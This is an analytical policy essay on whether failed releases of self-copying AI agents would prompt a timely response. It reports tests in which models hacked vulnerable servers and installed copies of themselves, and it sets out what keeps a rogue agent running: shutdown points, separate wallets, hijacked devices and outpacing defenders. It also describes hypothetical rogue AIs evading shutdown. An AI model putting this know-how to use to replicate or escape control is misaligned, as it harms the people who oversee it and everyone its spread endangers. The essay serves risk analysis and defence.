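| Unexpected | It surprises the people who need to change their minds | Uncertain | Uncertain |
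| Attribution | People believe that AI caused it | Pass | Uncertain |
| Backlash | People turn against further AI development | Fail | Uncertain |
| Response availability | A workable proposal already has supporters | Uncertain | Uncertain |

Harmless failures meet the criteria that depend on pranksters, since they have already happened, they came early, and their makers advertised them as the work of AI. They don't meet the criteria that require someone to be hurt or frightened. A harmful release would make a strong impression, but it may come late, and a criminal would try to hide the agent's part in it.

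Incidents usually make an impression when they disrupt daily life. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down and drivers queued for petrol. An earlier cyberattack on Ukraine's electricity grid was more sophisticated but is much less well known outside the security profession. An agent that stopped people from getting paid for a day might therefore have more political effect than a more sophisticated one that copied itself across a thousand servers.

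How suddenly a failure happens depends on the agent. A hijacked swarm could do its damage in an afternoon, while a fraud might take months to come to light. People's surprise also depends on what they have seen before, so a second ChaosGPT would surprise few people who remember the first.

The backlash criterion is stricter than the early-warning argument requires. The researchers who proposed it want AI development to stop, so by their criterion a warning fails if it only leads people to build better defences. For the early-warning argument, defences that work are enough, but harmless failures have achieved little even by this easier standard.

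People can do more about the last criterion than about the others. Policy researchers have suggested shared incident criteria and a public registry of companies' emergency plans, and Ball has proposed a way to identify agents. But none of these ideas has the kind of organised support that Birkland found important.

### What people must understand beforehand

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks a failure warns only people who already understand what it means. They have to know beforehand that such a failure would be a sign of danger, recognise it quickly when it happens, and know what to do next. Her own warning was ChatGPT. She had studied language and computing, so she drew a long chain of conclusions as soon as she saw a computer hold a conversation, and she later left her job to campaign.

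Elmore imagines an AI that kills several thousand intensive-care patients to minimise cost and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have settled on an explanation or lost interest. Elmore concludes that campaigners should do the slow work of persuading people now, because any benefit they get from a disaster will be proportional to that work.

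When Bonta sued over the Hugging Face attack, he needed no theory of rogue AI, because the law already covered companies that mislead and endanger the public. Officials can therefore act on a failure that they understand only as negligence, but they will then produce remedies for negligence, which may not fit a danger that comes from somebody outside any company. Elmore's advice also fits easily with the idea of policy windows. As one reader replied, campaigners can spend most of their time persuading people and still keep a finished proposal ready for when officials want one.

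Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is more pessimistic and expects a frightened public to make matters worse. A warning can frighten people, but they need a detailed understanding to respond well, and that takes years to build. Hasty rules might slow the most careful developers more than the reckless ones and be hard to remove. A frightening event could even persuade governments to invest more in AI because it seems so powerful.

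Bensinger roughly estimated the effects of a warning shot, by which he meant an event at least a tenth as deadly and shocking as the attacks of 11 September 2001. No failed release so far has come close to that. He described his estimates as very unreliable. In a world where advanced AI would otherwise arrive in 2050, he gave a warning shot in 2023 an 85% chance of having no major effect, a 12% chance of making things much worse and a 3% chance of making them much better. On these estimates, a warning shot that had a major effect would do harm four times out of five.

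Bensinger argues that a good outcome requires people to get many things right, so a random change is more likely to disturb something right than to correct something wrong. This would be persuasive if responses to shocks were random, but Kingdon and Birkland give reasons to think they aren't, since officials mostly choose from proposals already prepared. If those proposals are bad, Bensinger's prediction could still come true.

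### Competitors who are afraid to wait

A company can understand a warning perfectly and still not slow down, because its rival might not. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two competitors racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human intellectual work. Let V be its value, π the chance that it is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe to each competitor, I the cost of deploying it, and S the share of the value that goes to whoever comes second. The payoffs are

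Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A competitor deploys first if leading pays better than following. The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out and leaves the condition

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

Suppose that I is 10, π is 0.5 and the winner takes everything, so that S is 0. Each competitor will deploy once V exceeds 20, however bad the catastrophe would be. If D is 100, the leader's expected payoff is negative until V reaches 120. Tan calls the range from 20 to 120 the "suicide region". If a warning shot convinces everyone that D is really 200, the upper limit rises to 220, but the competitors still deploy once V exceeds 20.

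A warning can even speed up the race. Suppose D is 100 and each competitor thinks its own system is five percentage points more likely to be safe than its rival's. Going first now seems to each of them to protect the world as well as win the prize, so the threshold falls from 20 to 10. If D then doubles, the threshold falls to zero.

The result depends on the assumption that the winner takes nearly everything while both sides suffer equally from a catastrophe. Tan also compares going first only with letting the rival go first, not with neither side deploying. An earlier model from the research organisation RAND, which Tan discusses, covers the period before a race has started. In that model, both sides can hold back if the expected harm from a catastrophe is greater than the advantage of being first.

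Tan treats a warning as information about D, but competitors could also learn from a failure that their own systems are less safe than they thought. If both competitors lower π from 0.5 to 0.25, the threshold in Tan's formula doubles from 20 to 40. Some warnings could therefore slow the race a little without new laws.

Tan accepts that a warning will work if it leads governments to change the payoffs, either by sharing the prize or by imposing a cost that only the leader bears. In the example, a liability of 100 on the leader if its system proves unsafe would raise the threshold from 20 to 120. Tan wants companies to deposit the money before they deploy, and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. California's lawsuit is a much weaker version of this, because the state is asking for money afterwards and may not win.

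OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 only partly fits the model. The company paused some work, at considerable cost, while its competitors carried on, but the pause was short. The model also covers only companies racing to build more capable AI. Nothing in it implies that a bank would refuse to improve its identity checks after a failed release, or that a government couldn't punish the person responsible.

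### Registering agents instead of banning them

Ball, who reported meeting people planning to release self-sovereign agents, thinks that banning such agents would be mostly a mistake, even though a ban is the obvious legal response to a frightening release. He expects self-sovereign agents to appear whatever governments do, and some of them to do useful, lawful work. If the law shut all of them out of the legitimate economy, they would have to fund themselves through crime. Ball compares this to the war on drugs, which worsened many of the drug trade's harms.

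He proposes that every agent carry a permanent identifier, like an American's Social Security number. If an agent works for someone, its identifier would lead back to that person, who would be responsible for what it does. A self-sovereign agent would have its own identifier. If it committed crimes, businesses could refuse to deal with it and the authorities could freeze its money, while a law-abiding agent could keep trading. The proposal would also limit what self-sovereign agents could do in the physical world, such as buying houses or operating bulldozers.

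Ball is undecided whether an identifier should belong to a single agent or to a whole family of models. With a family identifier, enough crimes by copies of one model could get all its self-sovereign copies banned. He thinks this would give the AI systems that help build later models a reason to make those models behave well. It would also punish agents that had done nothing wrong.

A registry is of little use without good checks, as the many empty registrations on the blockchain Base show. A criminal wouldn't register an agent honestly, so the scheme would work only if banks, cloud companies and websites turned unregistered agents away. Similar checks helped keep OpenLife's agents from earning money, which is some evidence that this could work. But people would also have to identify themselves more often. Ball wants to protect anonymous speech, and suggests that a system could confirm that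 someone is human without revealing who they are.

Registration doesn't rule out punishing people for reckless releases. Ball himself thinks deliberately releasing a swarm may one day be a crime. A government could let registered agents earn money but outlaw the release of unregistered ones. Prosecutors could then charge someone for releasing an unregistered agent even if it had failed and hurt nobody.

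The scheme is still little more than an outline, and Ball admits that very few people are working on even the basics. He doubts that the American government could build the system, because it lacks the competence and many Americans distrust federal identification schemes. He thinks a company or charity that doesn't exist yet may have to build it. If a frightening release made governments ready to act tomorrow, they would find it much easier to write a ban than to set up this scheme.

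## Whether the response would come before releases that cannot be stopped

Governments and companies could take a failed release seriously and agree on a response, but not finish it before somebody launches an agent that nobody can shut down. A provider can cancel an account in minutes, but an agent registry like Ball's could take years to build. Whether the response comes in time therefore depends on which protections people choose as well as on how quickly agents improve.

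### Who can stop a released agent

In April 2023, soon after AutoGPT came out, one commenter in an online discussion argued that agents like it might cause a useful scare. While pursuing some other goal, a later version might break into a cluster of powerful computers, or trick the staff into giving it access, and might even start copies of itself. But every copy would depend on OpenAI's model, so OpenAI could stop them all by banning the agent, and frightened governments might then agree on treaties to limit larger models. The commenter was more worried about agents built on models that anyone could download. No single company could shut those down, so the first scare might come too late.

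Open-weight models currently lag hosted ones by roughly three to seven months. If an agent on a new hosted model caused a scare tomorrow, people would have about that long to respond before anyone could run an equally capable agent outside any provider's control.

Governments can also order a provider to cut off access to its models. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing national security concerns it didn't define, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Officials can't cut off access to a model that people have already downloaded.

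An agent on an open-weight model still needs a computer, though, and every computer has an owner.

| Where the agent runs | Who can stop it | The main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| On a hosted model | The model's provider | Finding the right account |
| On an open-weight model, on one rented server | The company that owns the server | Noticing that a paying customer is an agent |
| On an open-weight model, on servers from many companies | All of those companies together | A single surviving copy can start again |
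| On an open-weight model, on hijacked machines | The owner of each machine | Most owners don't know about it |
| On an open-weight model, on the launcher's own machine | The launcher or the police | Finding the launcher |

People can also stop some agents by taking their money. Qu and colleagues expect that early developers will want a share of what their agents earn, so the developers may have all copies of an agent use one wallet. Whoever controls that wallet can cripple every copy by emptying it. Someone who releases agents as an open-ended experiment is more likely to give each copy its own wallet, which removes this weak point.

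### What an agent would need to keep running

METR named this danger "rogue replication" in 2024. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) credits METR with treating agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. In a set of tests called RepliBench, Black, Stickland and colleagues divided replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, stealing a model's weights, setting up a copy on a new computer, and keeping that copy running for a long time.

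A deliberate release makes several of these easier. The agent doesn't have to steal any weights, because the launcher has already downloaded them. The launcher can also provide some money and deal with identity checks. The AI Security Institute found in 2025 that models failed its identity-check test completely and would struggle to use ordinary banks without a human helper.

Qu and colleagues list other obstacles that a launcher can't remove in advance, such as account bans, scams and changing markets. But they think control by cloud companies and governments would affect only how common self-sovereign agents become, not whether they exist.

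An agent that copies itself can survive if it makes new copies at least as fast as defenders remove them. Suppose the number of copies doubles every three days. Defenders then have to remove half of the copies every three days to keep the number steady. If they do nothing for a month, one copy becomes about a thousand. If they then remove 90% of the copies at once, the remaining hundred will grow back to a thousand in ten days. The danger threshold therefore depends on the defenders as well as the agent, and it falls if they are slow or poorly organised.

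### How well models can copy themselves

The best model in the AI Security Institute's 2025 tests was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten tries on 15 of 20 types of task. A model that succeeds on only 7% of its attempts would meet this standard. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that success rates on the institute's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The institute still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computers. It had seen no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously, but whoever launches an agent can tell it to do so.

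Air and colleagues tested the whole process in May 2026. They told models to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of an AI model there. In attempts that the model didn't refuse, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded 6% of the time, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded 81% of the time. OpenAI's models went from 0% to 33% in about seven months. These hosted models couldn't copy their own weights, so they installed an open-weight model instead.

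The open-weight models did copy themselves. The best of them, Qwen3.6-27B, matched OpenAI's 33% and is small enough to run on a single specialised chip that rents for one or two dollars an hour. In one trial it spread from a server in Canada to servers in the United States, Finland and India in under three hours, without human help after the first instruction.

The servers were easy targets. Each had a single planted flaw and no further defences, and the agent knew where to find it. Each also had the expensive chips that a copy needs, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines is probably the main obstacle to copying outside the laboratory.

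Jamieson O'Reilly, the security researcher who found the exposed OpenClaw control panels, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". He adds in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* that an agent would be easy to notice if it sent 100 gigabytes across a company's network every time it broke into a new machine. Air and colleagues reply that companies working with AI often move files of that size, and that a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while the typical company takes ten days to detect an intrusion. But the ten-day figure comes from ordinary intrusions, and a program that keeps moving huge files may be detected sooner. O'Reilly's point is persuasive for well-monitored networks but weaker for machines that nobody monitors.

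Anthropic published the newest measurements on those machines in October. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) looked at cheap connected devices such as smart ovens and unbranded television boxes. One small model got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Small models could already do many of the separate steps of copying themselves but made mistakes when combining them. The larger GLM-5.2 could complete the whole sequence in a simplified test, which left out some security steps, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model tested that did so.

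Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate, and that small self-copying agents may be possible soon afterwards. Nobody could switch off such an agent from a central point, but it would spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling over days. The supply of devices is large. According to Cybernews, one criminal network controlled more than 1.8 million hijacked Android devices in 2025. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this warning because it sells hosted models and competes with companies that publish weights, but the measurements fit the trend that Air and colleagues found.

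Copying a model is easier than surviving a determined effort to stop it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether agents inside four leading AI companies could start running without the companies' knowledge. METR thought the agents could plausibly start a small rogue operation but couldn't make it highly robust. Vermes, in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, quotes METR's conclusion that such an operation would not have survived a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months. An agent that would fail inside a company like OpenAI might also last longer outside, because a company can search its own computers much more easily than governments can search everyone's.

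AI agents' ability to copy themselves is improving much faster than their ability to earn enough to cover their costs. OpenLife's agents made $5 in twelve weeks, while renting one of the chips used in Air and colleagues' test costs about $170 to $340 a week. An agent that hijacks machines doesn't need the income, so the first agents that are hard to stop may be criminal ones.

### How much time would be left

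In the illustrative example, agents pass the danger threshold after five doublings of six months each, or 30 months. Suppose that people laugh off or overlook the early failures and first take one seriously after three doublings. In general,

response window = (doublings to the threshold − doublings before the first failure taken seriously) × months per doubling

which here is (5 − 3) × 6 = 12 months. If capability doubles every three months, only six months remain. With the 4.7-month doubling time measured recently, the window is about nine months. These figures are only rough, as even the measured doubling times are uncertain. As of January 2026, METR had timed human experts on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks.

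Recognition could also come later than three doublings. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that harm doesn't grow in proportion to ability. An AI that is a tenth of the way to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) won't destroy a tenth of the planet. If agents do almost no damage until shortly before they can do a lot, people may not take them seriously until the fourth doubling, which would leave six months at the slower pace and three at the faster one.

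The open-weight lag restores some of this time if the alarming failure involves a hosted model. With a four-month lag, the 12-month window for agents that no provider can cut off becomes 16 months, and the six-month window becomes ten.

The next table shows how long some real responses took.

| Response | Time taken |
|---|---|
| OpenAI stops training its most capable models after the second escape, September 2026 | Same day |
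| DARPA sets up CERT after the Morris worm | 12 days |
| Japan bans sarin after the subway attack | About a month |
| California sues OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack | About 4 months |
| The European Commission prepares formal proceedings after the same attack | 5 to 6 months |
| The EU's AI Act goes from proposal (April 2021) to fines for developers of general-purpose models (August 2026) | 64 months |
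| The act's main rules for high-risk systems take effect | At least 80 months |

The AI Act would have come far too late for either window. Even if the Commission had proposed it on the day of the first attempts in the example, agents would have passed the threshold 34 months before anyone could impose a fine. But fines are now available for general-purpose models, and a law that already exists when a failure happens can be used within months. Legislators can also write a simple law quickly, as Japan's did, though only after a mass killing.

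The faster response times mostly measure when somebody started to act, which can be long before the danger is gone, as with CERT and the flaw behind the Morris worm. And some responses never come. *Will there be warning shots?* notes that more than five years after COVID-19 appeared, governments had done little to restrict experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though experts still couldn't rule out a laboratory leak as its cause.

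Companies could save time by deciding in advance what to do once models can copy themselves. According to Air and colleagues, two companies have moved away from doing so. Anthropic's safety policy originally treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards. The company downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the policy's thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved self-replication to a research category, so it no longer holds up a model's release.

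No deliberate release has yet failed in a way that most people recognised as a warning, so by the strict definition the response window hasn't opened. If the Hugging Face break-in served as the warning in July instead, nearly five months of the window had passed by early December.

### Exercises in which the players ran out of time

One participant has described a scenario exercise in Washington in which people got an unmistakable warning, acted on it and still lost. The players, who included well-known AI thinkers and former government officials, worked from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about a race to build superintelligence. When an AI openly went rogue, they shut down AI worldwide and unplugged the servers. But this took a few months of game time, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that it would probably find a way to regain power. They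 had also switched off the other AI systems that might have helped them fight it.

RAND ran a similar exercise four times in 2025 with different players, including current and former US officials. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour game that begins with a huge cyberattack of unknown origin that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible and have spread around the world.

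The players' first problem was working out who had launched the attack. If it was China, they wanted to confront it, but if it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help to lock down networks, and they couldn't do both. All four groups also doubted that the United States could shut down connected machines on a large scale. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, how to reach the companies that ran them or how a shutdown would affect the economy. Many players thought that a rogue AI that had spread so widely might be nearly impossible to deal with, and that the useful work had to happen before the crisis.

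These games can't show how likely such a defeat is. In Washington, the players themselves judged that they had lost, assuming an opponent with abilities nobody has been able to test. In RAND's story, the agents had spread before the players learned about them, so the designers had decided in advance that the response would be late. Both games were exploratory. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* contrasts exploratory games with analytic ones, which researchers control like experiments and repeat many times to test a specific hypothesis.

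An exploratory game can still show what people would need and don't have. Smith and colleagues use theirs to list the information, abilities and plans that officials ask for under pressure. The doubts about a shutdown carry more weight because four separate groups raised them. Some of what was missing, such as a list of vital systems and a contact number for each company, would take weeks to prepare, so preparing it in advance could save that time later.

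### Why there may be more time than this

One forecast with specific dates has already proved too pessimistic. *AI 2027* (Ånestrand, 2025), a variation on the scenario of the same name, imagined people starting to release self-copying agents in mid-2026, after somebody published the weights of a capable enough model. By November there would be about 100,000 agents, too many to remove without shutting down most data centres. Nobody has reported anything close to that number.

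Cost is one likely reason. If each of those agents needed a chip that rents for a dollar an hour, together they would cost $2.4 million a day. Agents can share chips, which would lower the bill, but somebody would still have to pay it or steal the computing power. Early agents that rent their computers are therefore likely to stay few, and a sudden increase would show up in cloud companies' accounts. Qu and colleagues suggest that providers look for unusual patterns of automated server purchases, which they could do without a new law.

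Defenders will have better AI too. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) objects that the original scenario gives one AI extraordinary powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays about the same. In the same scenario, medicine has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029. A world with such medicine could also build defences that seem unrealistic today.

Better defences could change the timing a great deal by raising the danger threshold. Suppose the capability an agent needs to pass it doubles every 12 months, while agents' actual capability doubles every six. Agents then take 60 months to pass the threshold instead of 30, and if people first take a failure seriously after 18 months, they have 42 months to respond instead of 12. If agents' capability doubles every three months, the same defences extend the response time only from six months to 11. If defences improve as fast as agents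 do, agents never pass the threshold.

However, a defence works only where somebody has installed it. AI may find and repair flaws in software within hours, but many owners of smart ovens and television boxes will never install the repair, just as many administrators hadn't installed the patch against the Slammer worm when it spread. But banks, cloud companies and large websites can each protect millions of people by changing their own systems.

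Agents may also become hard to remove before they can do grave harm. A slow network of hijacked ovens would be an example, and Zhou and Freeman, as quoted by Cybernews, advise people to prepare for a world where such agents "are here to stay". Such a network would be a persistent warning that people couldn't easily dismiss as a one-off stunt. But whoever controls the network, or the agents themselves, could replace the old model with a stronger one as soon as somebody publishes it. In Ånestrand's scenario, most of the existing agents switch to a far more capable leaked model within about a month.
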